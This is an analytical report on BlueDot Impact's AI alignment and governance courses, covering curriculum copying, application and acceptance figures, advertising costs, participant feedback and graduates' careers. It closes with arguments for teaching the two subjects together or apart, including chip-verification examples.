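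TAISI, the University of Toronto's group, says in *Alignment Fellowship F25* (2025) that its curriculum is "(almost) a copy" of BlueDot's alignment course, "for ease of access". The last seven of its eight weekly topics match the version BlueDot introduced in June 2024, so Toronto's alignment students got the same single week on technical governance as BlueDot's.

BlueDot has made its courses easier to copy but has not tried to support every variation. In 2024 it published its exercises, session plans, guidance on running the courses and most of its software. Local groups could use its online platform for the standard courses. BlueDot considered opening the platform to customised versions, but decided its small team could not make it work reliably with all the changes groups wanted. When it helped a few groups directly, it also found that involving a third party in a small course could create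 more work than it saved. It thought student groups could manage with a shared document and some online forms.

Groups copy from each other too. BASIS, a student group at Berkeley, adapted its autumn 2025 policy syllabus from Harvard's rather than BlueDot's. The four questions in the spring 2026 *Policy Fellowship* run by CAIAC, a group at Columbia, are word for word the ones Harvard used a year earlier. *Intro Seminars*, a template web page for new groups, advertises four sessions on alignment and governance and has a placeholder where the organiser inserts a link.

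This copying is weak evidence that organisers approve of how a curriculum divides the subjects. A volunteer starting a course can use BlueDot's curriculum for free, while writing a new one takes weeks and may produce something worse. The Harvard and MIT organisers admired Ngo's curriculum and thought that anything they wrote from scratch would have been much worse. But when the USC founder asked why they had not used the Center for AI Safety's technical material, one of them replied that they hadn't really considered it and probably should have. USC had tried parts of both, and the founder had the impression that students preferred the center's material, especially the coding.

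In August 2026, Dillan organised two unofficial five-day reading groups to work through the curriculum of BlueDot's AGI Strategy course, which he had applied for and not got into. He wanted to practise facilitating, but he evidently also thought the material was worth a week of his evenings. Groningen's switch to a broader course is better evidence about the choice between designs, because its organisers already had a course they could have kept using.

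## What do application and enrolment figures show about demand?

About 260 people applied for the summer 2021 round of AGI Safety Fundamentals. More than 1,100 applied for a single governance round in 2024, and BlueDot now counts over 10,000 alumni. It is hard to tell whether separate courses contributed to this growth, because over the same years BlueDot gained money, staff and publicity, and ChatGPT became popular.

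### Applications, offers and alumni

The organisers have counted different things at different times, so few rows of this table are directly comparable.

| When | Courses | What the organisers counted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2021 | Alignment, with some governance cohorts | 258 or 268 applications, 168 participants accepted | 65% or 63% |
| Early 2022 | Alignment | 450 applications, 342 offers | 76% |
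| 2023 | All courses | 800 or 900 people trained | |
| By March 2024 | AI safety courses | Over 2,000 graduates | |
| August 2024 | Governance | Over 1,100 applications | |
| 2024 | All courses | 3,500 people trained, probably a running total | |
| By mid-2025 | All courses, including biosecurity | About 5,000 people trained | |
| 2026 | AGI Strategy | More than half of applications rejected | Under 50% |
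| 2026 | Frontier AI Governance | About 75% of applicants rejected | About 25% |
| By late 2026 | All courses, including biosecurity | Over 10,000 alumni | |

The organisers' report on summer 2021 gives 268 applications in one place and 258 in another, but the difference hardly changes the acceptance rate. A later account from the team says 230 people applied, so the 230 people described as participants in the team's 2022 job advert were probably applicants.

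BlueDot Impact made 342 offers for the 2022 alignment course and later counted all 342 people as participants when it calculated how many had gone into AI safety, though some may have declined the offer.

The totals for later years are rougher. In March 2024, BlueDot Impact reported over 2,000 graduates of its AI safety courses since 2022. But the timeline on its website lists 400 participants for 2022 and 900 people trained in 2023, a total of 1,300. Other rounds in 2022 may account for the difference. In a June 2024 appeal to donors, BlueDot Impact still gave a total of 2,000, apparently including biosecurity, and put the number for 2023 at 800.

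The timeline's figure of 3,500 for 2024 could be that year's intake or a running total. BlueDot Impact used 3,500 as a running total when it announced that it was merging its websites, and this is probably the right reading. If so, BlueDot trained between 1,500 and 2,200 people in 2024, well short of the 3,000 it had told donors to expect. If all 3,500 took courses that year, it beat its forecast. In the same announcement, BlueDot counted participants from 110 countries, ten fewer than in its appeal to donors, although a running total of countries can't fall. BlueDot has clearly grown several times over, but these figures are too imprecise to measure its growth in any one year.

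### Falling acceptance rates

The organisers used to accept most applicants. The 2022 alignment course had 1.3 applicants for each offer. By 2026, BlueDot Impact was rejecting more than half of the applications to AGI Strategy. It rejected about 75% of applications to Frontier AI Governance, which had roughly four applicants for each place.

A shortage of facilitators probably doesn't explain the fall in the share of applicants accepted. In 2021 the organisers accepted only as many suitable applicants as they had facilitators for. This limit still applied in 2024, when Jones (2024) wrote in *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* that the number of facilitators had usually limited places. BlueDot then hired Teaching Fellows, who each lead five to ten cohorts. With more places, it would have accepted a larger share of applicants if applications and standards had stayed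 the same. Either applications grew faster than places or BlueDot became stricter, or probably both.

The governance course was already selective in August 2024, when BlueDot Impact received the 1,100 applications. BlueDot had budgeted for 400 students in a round in its appeal to donors two months earlier. If the August round was about that size, BlueDot accepted a little over a third of applicants.

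BlueDot Impact found that 32% of the people it rejected from its April 2024 governance course had misunderstood the course's focus. One of its invented examples is a bank's lawyer who has to make sure the bank complies with the EU's AI Act and wants to learn about corporate AI governance. The course was for people who wanted to shape the rules. In 2026 BlueDot still thought that most of the people it turned away from its Frontier AI Governance course had applied to the wrong course, and it suggested professional certificates to those who wanted help with compliance.

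The alignment course had the same problem. BlueDot Impact's *Top Mistakes in AI Alignment Course Applications* gives 35% for the June 2024 round, based on a language model's sorting of the rejected applications and spot checks by staff. Its invented example is an engineer who builds recommendation systems for clothing brands and wants to make them fair and reliable. The two percentages are close, so neither subject's application count seems much more inflated than the other's.

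Neither analysis shows how many of the misdirected applicants had picked the wrong one of BlueDot's two AI courses. A combined course would not have had to reject them for that reason, so separate courses may increase the number of applications partly because some people apply to the wrong one.

By the time BlueDot Impact published its advice to applicants, one staff member had reviewed about 1,000 applications for Technical AI Safety, the alignment course's successor. The reviewer did not say how many rounds this covered, so the figure may not be comparable to the 1,100 for governance.

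### Advertising to engineers and policy people

At the start of 2023, BlueDot did no marketing and relied on word of mouth. A year later, recommendations still mattered far more than adverts. Jones found that about 51% of applicants to the March 2024 alignment course, and 60% of those accepted, came because someone recommended it. BlueDot accepted 63% of applicants who heard about the course on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, and 58% of those from 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. It accepted only 14% of those who came from LinkedIn adverts, and a third of the people it accepted from there dropped out.

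BlueDot Impact did better with its June 2024 alignment course, for which it aimed most of its adverts at people working in machine learning and software. *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) reports a cost per accepted applicant of £227.59 on LinkedIn and £345.30 on Twitter. A single application cost £1,575 on Reddit, and BlueDot accepted nobody from there. BlueDot thought that clicks and applications cost at least twice as much as they had for its biosecurity course because more advertisers compete to reach software professionals than bioscience professionals.

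The first paid campaign for the governance course followed in August. BlueDot described its results relative to earlier campaigns, which is enough for a rough comparison:

- **Twitter:** the cost per accepted applicant fell by about 11%. The June alignment campaign must have been the other of BlueDot's two Twitter campaigns, so an accepted governance applicant cost about £307.
- **LinkedIn:** governance came second out of four campaigns. The others were apparently alignment in March, which had gone very badly, biosecurity in May and alignment in June. Biosecurity was probably the cheapest. If so, governance cost less than the £228 for alignment in June.

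Accepted governance applicants therefore seem to have been slightly cheaper to find. I would not expect a much larger saving from a campaign run with two months of extra practice.

Either of two other factors could explain the 11% gap even if both subjects were equally popular. Advertisers bid up the price of reaching engineers, and BlueDot judged the two groups by different criteria, so being "accepted" did not mean quite the same thing in each.

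In tests of individual adverts during its June campaign, BlueDot Impact paid $1.31 to $1.49 per click for those with technical references. Three adverts about AI risks or malfunctions cost about the same with general technology professionals ($1.36 to $1.46) but more with machine learning professionals ($1.63 to $1.87). This is a small hint that machine learning professionals may have found technical content more appealing than warnings.

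Clicks are weak evidence of interest in a subject. On LinkedIn, the governance advert that promoted a certificate brought in the cheapest clicks and applications, but its applicants were among the least likely to be accepted. BlueDot's adverts in Politico, a news outlet read by people in politics, did surprisingly badly. BlueDot blamed cluttered designs with tiny text, so the poor results are weak evidence about whether policy people wanted a course.

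Applicants who came from an advert are also hard to identify. Jones (2024), in *What do applicants mean when they say they come from LinkedIn?*, surveyed 125 applicants who had mentioned LinkedIn without giving details. Of the 47 who replied and could remember, 15 had seen an advert and 26 had seen somebody else's post.

Paid adverts can explain only part of the demand for governance. They brought in about 15% of the applicants accepted in August 2024. Their share of all applications may have been higher, if BlueDot again accepted a smaller proportion of applicants who came through adverts, but most applicants probably found the course some other way.

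### Why the totals don't separate the subjects

BlueDot Impact's 10,000 alumni include everyone who took a biosecurity course, and may include some people more than once. BlueDot Impact refers to 10,000 people, which suggests that it counts each person once, but it doesn't explain how it counts someone who takes AGI Strategy and then Frontier AI Governance. Counting such people twice could make a large difference to the total, because BlueDot Impact says most people start with AGI Strategy and then specialise.

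The courses are also shorter now, so some of the growth since 2025 probably comes from people who would not have signed up for three months of study.

Enrolment also depends on donors. In its 2024 appeal, BlueDot asked for $200,000 to $400,000 to train 400 students, or $500 to $1,000 per student. Good Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, lists a later grant to BlueDot of $25.6 million over three years. At those prices the grant could pay for at least 25,000 places, although BlueDot also spends money on other programmes. Without the money, far fewer people would have taken a course, even though just as many might have wanted one.

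The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 makes comparisons over time particularly difficult. The summer 2021 and early 2022 rounds took place before it, and all the later figures in the table come from after it. The organisers also began recruiting for alignment and governance separately in 2023, so comparing applications before and after that change would also measure the effect of ChatGPT. When BlueDot Impact opened applications for the 2023 governance course, it noted increasing interest in the subject and expected to turn people away for lack of capacity.

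Only the comparison between summer 2021 and early 2022, when governance first had its own full track, avoids this problem. Applications rose from about 260 for the whole programme to 450 for alignment alone, so the new track evidently did not leave alignment short of applicants. But the later applicants could have heard about the course from the 168 people who had just taken it, so applications might have risen as much, or more, with a single track.

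### What would show that splitting raised demand?

Application counts for each course would help, but they could overstate demand if some people apply to more than one. Suppose a combined course attracts 300 applicants, and the two courses that replace it attract 200 each. Applications have risen by a third, but if 120 people applied to both courses, only 280 different people applied, and demand has fallen slightly. BlueDot could check this by matching names across courses in its own records. It would also need to apply the same admissions standard throughout, so that an applicant such as a bank lawyer doesn't count as new demand for AI policy.

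BlueDot could measure demand better with an experiment. It could show half of an audience an advert for a combined course and the other half an advert for a choice of two, then compare how many suitable people applied per pound spent. Both groups would see the same AI news in the same weeks, so an event like ChatGPT's release would not bias the comparison. At the June 2024 LinkedIn price of about £76 per application, 200 applications for each version would cost roughly £30,000. That should be enough to detect whether one version attracted a quarter more people, but not whether it attracted a few per cent more.

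The results would apply mainly to people who respond to adverts, but most applicants come through recommendations. To learn about them, BlueDot could add a question to the application form asking whether they would still have applied if the course had covered both subjects. People are not very good at predicting what they would have done, but adding the question would take almost no effort. Local groups such as Georgia Tech's could try something similar by alternating designs each term.

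## What did participants say, and what did graduates go on to do?

BlueDot has published a lot of feedback on its alignment course, mostly from the rounds that began in March and June 2024, but very little on its governance course. Its one detailed published study of graduates' careers covers the alignment course of early 2022. Most people who gave feedback liked the course, and about a third of the 2022 group now work in AI safety. It is much less clear how many of them would have ended up working in the field without the course.

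### Feedback on the alignment course

After the March 2024 round, BlueDot surveyed everyone it had accepted, including people who had dropped out early. Jones (2024), in *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, sorted the answers by theme. People most often said they valued the readings and exercises (63% of responses) and the group discussions (50%). Only 7% mentioned career guidance, and 6% wanted more technical content. Surveying dropouts was a good idea, but Jones doesn't say how many people replied or how many of them had dropped out.

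Participants also rated individual readings on the course website. The core readings averaged 4.35 out of 5 across 6,118 ratings. Ratings for the later weeks are probably a little inflated, because people who had lost interest were no longer there to rate the readings.

Very low ratings came about equally from people who found a reading too easy and people who found it too hard. Jones concluded that the level was about right and that BlueDot did not need to split the course by technical skill. Jones was probably right, because very low ratings were rare. If they had been common, the even split could have meant that the course suited neither group, which was the problem with the old Cambridge reading group.

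BlueDot Impact interviewed participants in the June round, choosing people with different levels of technical background, but does not say how many. It invited people who had dropped out, but none replied, so all the interviewees had completed the taught part of the course. Several said, without prompting, that it was the best course they had ever taken.

As a small test of memory, BlueDot asked interviewees to explain how models are trained with human feedback, about eight weeks after the session on it. Most remembered the general idea and knew that the method can reward flattery or convincing mistakes, but few could describe the steps in detail, such as training a second model to predict people's judgements. That level of understanding is probably enough for someone who will work on policy, but a future researcher would need to study the method again.

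### Which risks, and which subject?

Some of the people BlueDot interviewed thought the course focused too much on near-term risks and could mislead students about how much was at stake. An equal number thought it focused too much on long-term risks, which sounded to them like science fiction. BlueDot gave no total, so each group could have been as few as two people or as many as ten.

In its review of the June round, BlueDot Impact said that participants commonly failed to grasp the impact of catastrophic risks, and some facilitators agreed that the course was not clear enough about its focus. BlueDot planned to rewrite the second session to correct this. It was entitled to decide what its course was about, but the change would presumably have pleased only one of the two groups.

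Interviewees often said they would like a course on AI policy and regulation, and many had applied for BlueDot's governance course or planned to. This is the best published evidence that alignment students wanted to learn about governance too. However, the interviewees had all finished the course, so they were an enthusiastic group. Some also wanted a more advanced technical course. BlueDot does not report asking whether they would have preferred one course on both subjects. Some people who took both courses complained about repeated material.

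One policy analyst took the alignment course and found it very helpful at work. The analyst said that most science policy moves slowly enough to get by without technical training, but that AI moves fast and many people publish misinformation about it. Judging by their job, the analyst belonged on the governance course, and BlueDot's admissions process could easily have sent them there.

Participants didn't always realise how much governance work the alignment course allowed. One worried that the final project had to involve machine learning engineering, although BlueDot would also have accepted a governance proposal.

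In the June feedback, only the governance session's discussions drew much specific comment. Some participants and a facilitator said that the conversation became centred on the United States, or led people to assume that Russia was a bad actor. This problem is harder for governance than for alignment because export controls affect people very differently depending on where they live, while a method for inspecting a neural network works the same way everywhere. A single session, with readings partly about American policy, left little time for other views.

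### Attendance and projects

Attendance and project submissions are better evidence than participants' opinions because they also cover people who stopped replying to emails. The table combines Jones's figures with those in BlueDot's review of the June round.

| Alignment round | Attended the last taught session | Submitted a project | Submissions judged high-quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 44% (estimate) | 17% | Not given |
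| March 2024 | 71% or 74% | 36% | 42% |
| June 2024 | 67% | 50% | 56% |

BlueDot says it was not tracking attendance at the start of 2023, so the 44% is a best estimate. For March 2024, Jones gave a figure of 74% in July, but BlueDot later used 71% when comparing March with June. Attendance fell slightly from March to June on either figure. BlueDot suspects this was because it added a session in June, which gave people another week in which to drop out.

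Projects improved much more. By June, 28% of all participants submitted a high-quality project, up from 15% in March. BlueDot had stopped moving people into new cohorts for the project phase, a practice that several facilitators and a few participants had criticised. It had also introduced templates, weekly goals and examples of good projects, so it could not tell which change had helped most. In June it also hired judges more formally, having previously relied on staff, facilitators and other contacts. The change of judges could explain some of the rise in quality, but not the rise in submissions.

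Attendance also depended on who BlueDot admitted. Jones found that in the March round, professionals attended an average of 7.6 sessions, undergraduates 5.9 and high school students 4.5. The governance course could therefore have had better attendance than the alignment course, even with worse sessions, if it attracted more professionals.

### Little feedback on governance

BlueDot doesn't seem to have published a matching review of the governance course. The index of BlueDot Impact's *Blog* up to October 2024 lists the March alignment retrospective, the interviews with alignment participants and the study of alignment graduates. The only post labelled as being about the governance course discusses advertising.

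Most of what BlueDot has published about governance participants' opinions comes from remarks in its alignment reports. In one, BlueDot says that governance participants, unlike alignment participants, had asked for less pair work and more whole-group discussion. Both courses used pairs about equally often, so BlueDot thought the difference probably came from the subject or the audience. In another report, Jones says that early data from the April 2024 governance round suggested that keeping cohorts together helped people continue into the project phase. BlueDot evidently had attendance data for governance but did not publish it.

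In one testimonial, a student told BlueDot that they could now hold their own "in AI governance conversations" with experts. BlueDot chose this comment for a summary of its own achievements, so it is weak evidence about the average student.

### Two individual views of the newer courses

An undated post by a software engineer, *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course*, is warmly positive. The engineer had done some reading beforehand, but the course introduced areas of research they had not seriously explored. They decided to start an interpretability project because of the course material on it. They valued the discussions most, because these brought out disagreements in the field and kept the engineer on schedule during a busy few weeks.

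A microbiologist in Nigeria who took AGI Strategy liked its emphasis on incentives and institutions as well as technology, and its push towards a practical project. Their project was a plan to detect outbreaks in places with no disease surveillance. They had a vague idea for it beforehand and narrowed it down during the course. They criticised discussions of AGI strategy for assuming strong institutions and reliable infrastructure, which many countries lack. They also felt that the community around the course favoured certain kinds of people and places. This is similar to the complaint about the alignment course's governance session.

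Each is the view of one person who finished a course and cared enough to write about it. They show what a course can do for someone, but not how often.

### From 18 people to 123

In May 2024, BlueDot Impact published a study of the people who had taken its alignment course in early 2022. Staff had estimated from application forms and CVs that 18 of them were working on AI safety when they were accepted. Two years later, staff searched for the same people online and sent them a survey, and counted 123 working in the field roughly full-time.

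BlueDot divided the 105 into two groups:

- **85 people** had said in their applications that they wanted to work on AI safety and had at least a tentative plan. BlueDot thinks the course helped them find good roles sooner and do better in them.
- **20 people** had planned a different career or had no career plan. BlueDot credits their move into the field mainly to the course.

BlueDot reports the final share as 37%, slightly above the 36% that 123 out of 342 gives. More importantly, 342 is the number of offers BlueDot made, and in 2022 it had no reliable record of who attended. Some of the 123 may have come to only one or two sessions. With attendance records, BlueDot could at least have checked whether people who came every week were more likely to enter the field than people who hardly came.

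BlueDot's breakdown of the 105 is also correct only if all 18 people who began in the field were still there two years later. BlueDot doesn't confirm this, give the survey's response rate, or say exactly what counted as working on AI safety. Searching online could have missed people who don't advertise their jobs, so 123 may be too low.

The study does not separate technical jobs from governance jobs, so it can't show how many alignment students went on to work in policy. The same round had a governance track, whose graduates would have been a natural comparison, but BlueDot has not published a similar study of them.

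### How much did each new worker cost?

BlueDot estimated that the course cost about £440 per student, or about £150,000 for 342 students. That is about £7,500 for each of the 20 people credited mainly to the course, which would be very good value for someone who goes on to spend years in the field.

The figure of 20 is less certain than the rest of the calculation. BlueDot first says that "most of the 20" would not be working in AI safety without the course, but counts all of them in its conclusion. If the right number is 12, the cost per person rises to about £12,500. Students who applied to the course without a career plan might also have entered the field anyway, since they may have lacked a plan only because they were young.

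Courses became more expensive for a while. BlueDot Impact's June 2024 appeal to donors, *Case for Support*, gives a cost per student of £1,200 for 2023 and an expected £550 for 2024. If the same proportion of students had changed career because of a course, each career change would have cost about £20,500 in 2023 and £9,400 in 2024. BlueDot expected its newer courses to have more effect than the 2022 one, which would lower these costs, but had not yet measured their effect.

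The same appeal mentions the rise from 5% to 37% but not the 20, so a donor who read only the appeal could easily have credited the course with all 105.

### What would have happened without the course?

BlueDot had no control group, so it cannot separate the effect of the course from everything else that happened between 2022 and 2024. Participants were already interested enough to apply, and ChatGPT came out during that period. Some may also have taken other programmes that influenced them more than this course did.

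Bernardi (2024) argued in *How educational courses help build fields* that because participants are already interested, "you'll never know the counterfactual". That is true for any single person, but organisers could estimate the average effect by comparing participants with similar people who did not take part.

BlueDot's figures imply something that such a comparison could test. At the start of the course, 324 people were not working in AI safety, and 105 of them (32%) later were. If the course was decisive for 20 of them, the other 85, or 26% of the 324, would have entered the field anyway. Small changes in that percentage make a large difference to the result:

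| Share who would have entered anyway | People added by the course | Cost per person added |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73 | £2,100 |
| 20% | 40 | £3,800 |
| 26% (implied by BlueDot's estimate) | 20 | £7,500 |
| 30% | 8 | £18,800 |

The true figure could be anywhere in this table or outside it. BlueDot may even have underestimated its effect, because some of the 85 people who already wanted to work in AI safety might have given up without the course.

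Rejected applicants are the obvious comparison group for graduates. BlueDot turned down 108 people in 2022 and could have looked them up online as it did its graduates. But they were presumably weaker on average, so a simple comparison would make the course look better than it was.

*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) suggests reducing this problem by comparing applicants who only just got in with those who only just missed out, since the two groups should be very similar. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, checked what 17 training programmes, including BlueDot's, had published and found that none had reported on any comparison group.

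According to BlueDot's own data, 14% of the applicants with the best admissions rating in the March 2024 alignment round went on to submit a high-quality project, compared with 12% of other participants, so a slightly higher rating probably meant very little. Jones also looked up a few people BlueDot had rejected and found that some were trying to get into AI safety or had already succeeded.

The 108 people rejected in 2022 would still be too few for a firm answer. If 26% of them had entered the field, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points, a range that runs from no effect to nearly 50 extra people. BlueDot has rejected far more applicants since then and could now run a much better comparison, with separate results for technical and governance courses.

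People who run other programmes raised two objections in the comments. One of these people, who had rated hundreds of applicants, mostly for ML4Good's bootcamps, said that the top three participants in a group of 15 often have more impact than the rest combined, and that none of those three would be near the cut-off. When another reader asked about exceptional participants, Thomas-Walters answered that they would also be the most likely to succeed without the programme. This seems right about getting a job, but a programme might still change what a very able person works on.

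Ryan Kidd of MATS, a research fellowship, said that its main aim was to get talented people into AI safety faster, not necessarily to recruit people who would never have joined otherwise. BlueDot could make the same case for the 85 people who entered the field after its course. If the course brought each of them in six months sooner, it added more than 40 years of work, which the £7,500 figure does not include. But BlueDot has not published an estimate of how much time the course saved them, and a comparison group would help with that estimate too.

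Even a good comparison of applicants would not show whether the field gained anything. If a graduate gets a job that would otherwise have gone to someone equally good, the course has not increased the amount of work that gets done. To find out how often this happens, someone would have to ask employers who else they could have hired. Thomas-Walters found nothing published on this by any of the 17 programmes.

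### Do 25% of graduates find impactful roles within six months?

In November 2026, BlueDot Impact said on its home page that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles within six months of completing a course". Thomas-Walters pointed out that BlueDot does not define an impactful role, say which graduates it counted or explain how it collected the data. An earlier version of the page gave the same figure, also without explanation.

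The missing details could greatly change what the figure means. Suppose 1,000 people finish a course, 400 of them answer a survey, and 100 of those have found a new role. BlueDot could accurately report that 25% of respondents had found one, but the share of all graduates might be little more than 10%, because people with good news are more likely to reply. The figure would also be higher if BlueDot counted people who moved from one suitable job to another. BlueDot offers career-change grants of $20,000 to $200,000, and does not say whether living on a grant counts as having a role.

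The 25% claim is hard to reconcile with an older one. In a 2025 job advert, BlueDot Impact said it had trained about 5,000 people and that around 1,000 graduates now worked in high-impact jobs, or about 20%. That count had no six-month limit and may have included people who had such jobs before they took a course, so the share should have been higher than 25%. Some graduates had probably finished too recently to have found such a job, and BlueDot may since have become better at placing people or changed its definition.

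The 2022 study offers little support, because it covered one alignment course and measured careers after two years. The 25% apparently also covers governance and biosecurity graduates, and BlueDot doesn't break it down by subject.

On the same home page, BlueDot says that it has more than 10,000 alumni and that "only a few thousand people" are working to make AI go well. A quarter of those alumni would be more than 2,500 people, a large part of the whole field. It seems more likely that BlueDot counts many roles outside AI safety, or that the 25% applies to a much smaller group than all its alumni, though the higher number is possible because many people do enter the field through BlueDot.

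## What are the arguments for teaching the two subjects together or apart?

BlueDot's career figures don't separate alignment from governance, so organisers still have to rely mainly on arguments to choose a design. Four arguments matter most. An organiser can act on more than one, for example by starting everyone together and splitting participants into tracks after a few weeks.

### Different jobs need different knowledge

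An interpretability researcher needs linear algebra and practice with neural networks, while someone drafting an AI bill needs to know how agencies enforce rules. If a short course can't teach both properly, and most students already know which kind of job they want, organisers should teach each group what it will use.

Alignment and governance jobs require different knowledge. Students in the Iliad Intensive, a month-long alignment course, are expected to know calculus, probability, information theory and deep learning before they arrive. A civil servant could have a long career in AI policy while knowing very little of this.

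The best objection to separate tracks is that introductory courses are too short to train anyone for a job. An organiser could reasonably spend the hours on what alignment and governance students will both need, and leave specialised material to later courses.

Some jobs also need both kinds of knowledge. BlueDot Impact tells applicants on its Technical AI Safety page that government testing bodies and companies' policy teams are hiring people who understand the systems being regulated, and that there are too few such people. BlueDot was recruiting for a technical course, so it had a reason to stress this.

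The better evidence for separation comes from group discussions, which Bernardi concluded work badly when members know very different things. But organisers can address this by sorting people into cohorts, as Groningen did, without writing two curricula.

### Newcomers can't choose between subjects they haven't seen

With separate courses, people have to choose between alignment and governance when they apply, which is when they know least about the field. If a survey of the whole field would help them choose better, and a bad choice would set them back significantly, they should all start in the same course.

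BlueDot evidently thinks some applicants are in this position, since it describes the early-career people it wants for Technical AI Safety as not yet knowing "what the jobs are". Lens Academy, a nonprofit that teaches about the risk from superintelligent AI, gives similar advice. In August 2026, its *Announcing Forecasting, Modeling, and Shaping AI Futures* recommended a six-week strategy course to people who had just finished an introduction, before they studied governance, alignment or control in depth.

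However, choosing the wrong course may do little harm. Someone who takes the wrong BlueDot course loses 30 or 40 hours and can then apply for the other one, which is also free. A survey course may also be a poor preview of the work. A student can't learn from an hour of reading about interpretability whether they would enjoy months of debugging experiments. In *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course*, a software engineer describes choosing a project because of a unit in a specialised course, not a general one.

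I know of no published figures on how many students change their preferred subject during a shared course. BlueDot and Lens both recommend a general course, but each is recommending its own. The argument for a shared course seems strong for a second-year student who could still choose either subject, but it is much weaker for someone with ten years' experience in machine learning who wants to use that experience.

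### Each group needs some of the other's knowledge

Technical AI governance connects alignment and governance. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) defines it as technical analysis and tools that support the governance of AI. Such work can help governments identify where they need to act, compare possible rules, or enforce the rules they choose. Unlike alignment, it does not aim to make AI systems themselves safer. For example, a method for checking how much computing power a company used in training is technical AI governance, while a training method that makes the model more honest is alignment.

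People who write rules without technical knowledge may ask for things that engineers can't deliver. Reuel and colleagues give the example of watermarks, hidden signals that identify text or images as AI-generated. The idea became popular with policymakers although it was unclear whether existing methods could do what they wanted.

A treaty shows in more detail how the subjects depend on each other. Suppose governments agree to ban training models above a certain amount of computing power unless inspectors can monitor the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the enforcement of such agreements into three problems. It covers only technical feasibility, so the last column of this table adds examples of the political and legal questions that remain.

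| Problem | Technical measures | Question for governments |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping monitored chips within the rules | Tamper-proof cameras, power measurements, rerunning declared training runs | Will a country let foreign inspectors into its data centres? |
| Getting all new chips into monitored sites | Tracking chips from the factory onwards | Will the countries where chipmakers operate agree to restrict sales? |
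| Finding hidden chips | Satellite images, records of power use | How will the law protect a whistleblower? |

Choosing the limit is difficult. As AI methods improve, a dangerous model may need less computing power, so negotiators would want to lower the limit over time, but inspectors would then have to find smaller sites. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but they may miss smaller ones. Smaller sites also employ fewer people who might reveal them. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the other two parts of the system do.

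That search would start with limited knowledge of where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It identified the sites of only 15% of the chips, though it was looking only for large facilities.

One argument for teaching the two subjects together is that a negotiator without technical training could push for a stricter limit and end up with a treaty that nobody can enforce, while an engineer with only technical training might design an inspection system that no government would accept. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that agreements on AI are likely to fail without working means of verification. It finds that the hardware for verification is feasible in principle, but that some parts are much less mature than others.

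One objection to teaching the subjects together is that people who work together don't have to study together. A negotiator needs to understand that a lower limit is harder to enforce, but that takes perhaps an hour to explain, and the negotiator can ask an engineer about the rest. In a guide to their open problems, Reuel and colleagues sort them by the reader's background, and all seven backgrounds are technical, from cryptography to hardware engineering. For most of this work, specialists who know what governments want are apparently needed more than generalists.

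I think this supports including one or two good sessions on the other subject in each course, like the governance session in BlueDot's later alignment course, but not necessarily teaching everyone together throughout. Organisers can also teach the overlap in a separate course, such as the one Lens has advertised on verifying the use of computing power.

If a session designed for engineers presents governance only as a set of engineering problems, though, students could easily miss the limits and risks of technical fixes. Reuel and colleagues warn against relying on such fixes for social problems. They say that solving every problem on their list would not solve AI governance, and that tools for monitoring chips could also help someone spy on legitimate chip users.

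None of these papers studies teaching. They are good evidence that the field needs people who understand some of both subjects, but they don't show that a mixed class is the best way to train them.

### More subjects leave less time for each

A course has a fixed number of hours, so every new topic takes time from another. If students need to study a topic closely before they can use it, a course that covers every topic may leave them unable to use any. Even Harvard's semester-long class ran short of time. Barak postponed the material on catastrophic risks and on companies' plans for managing them after one group exercise overran, though he blamed his own planning.

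The best-documented dispute is about agent foundations, the theoretical study of AI agents. BlueDot's alignment course dropped the topic in 2024, when it made governance compulsory. Reynolds estimates that the reading for the 2023 version took about 100 minutes.

BlueDot Impact said that its eight-week, part-time course "can't cover everything", and gave students a short guide to the areas it had left out, with two paragraphs on agent foundations. It called the field, in some ways, "the basic science of alignment", and acknowledged that researchers had no agreed definition of alignment. Leaving the field out therefore looks odd, since a course on alignment might be expected to spend an hour on what the word means.

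One person who had run an AI safety bootcamp was tempted to create a course on conceptual alignment, partly because BlueDot had dropped the topic. Participants would have needed to know the introductory material already, and would have met twice a week, once to discuss the readings and once to try out their own ideas. Bernardi agreed that later courses could be more specific.

Even this person thought BlueDot's decision was reasonable. They thought many beginners would wonder why they were studying agent foundations at all, and that such slow, theoretical work matters less if powerful AI will arrive soon. The second reason depends on when powerful AI arrives, so someone who expects it to take decades could agree with BlueDot about teaching and still want the topic back.

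Specialised courses now exist, but they don't suit everyone. The Iliad Intensive had a day on agent foundations in April 2026 and three more on related topics, and its organisers have published the materials. Students have to attend in person, full-time, for a month. *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* (Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2025) invited applications for a five-day event in Pittsburgh, but that was a research conference for about 35 people. A mathematician with a free month is therefore better off than in 2023, but a software engineer with a full-time job, who can still read the materials alone, has lost the chance to discuss the subject with a cohort and a facilitator.

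The dispute is weaker evidence against breadth than it first appears, because BlueDot mostly replaced one short topic with another. A single week with 100 minutes of reading was already a brief survey. To teach agent foundations in depth, BlueDot would have had to drop several other alignment topics as well as governance.

### Lens Academy's narrower course

Lens Academy was founded because its team thought existing introductions covered many topics but didn't go deep enough on the most important ones. People who finished them had heard of AI safety but often couldn't explain why alignment is hard. Lens focuses on misaligned superintelligence, meaning AI that is far more capable than people and pursues goals nobody intended. Its first trial had 20 students and lasted seven weeks.

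Lens then launched Superintelligence 101, a six-week beginner course built around *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. By August 2026, Lens was calling its beginner course AI Risk Fundamentals.

Lens Academy's *If Everyone Reads It, Nobody Dies* gives two reasons for choosing the book. The team had struggled to find readable material for newcomers, and chapters of the book were often the best available. They also thought it was unusually good at making newcomers worry about the risk. Their evidence for this was thin. It came from one organiser's trial book club and from several people who mentioned the book when applying to another organisation for advice.

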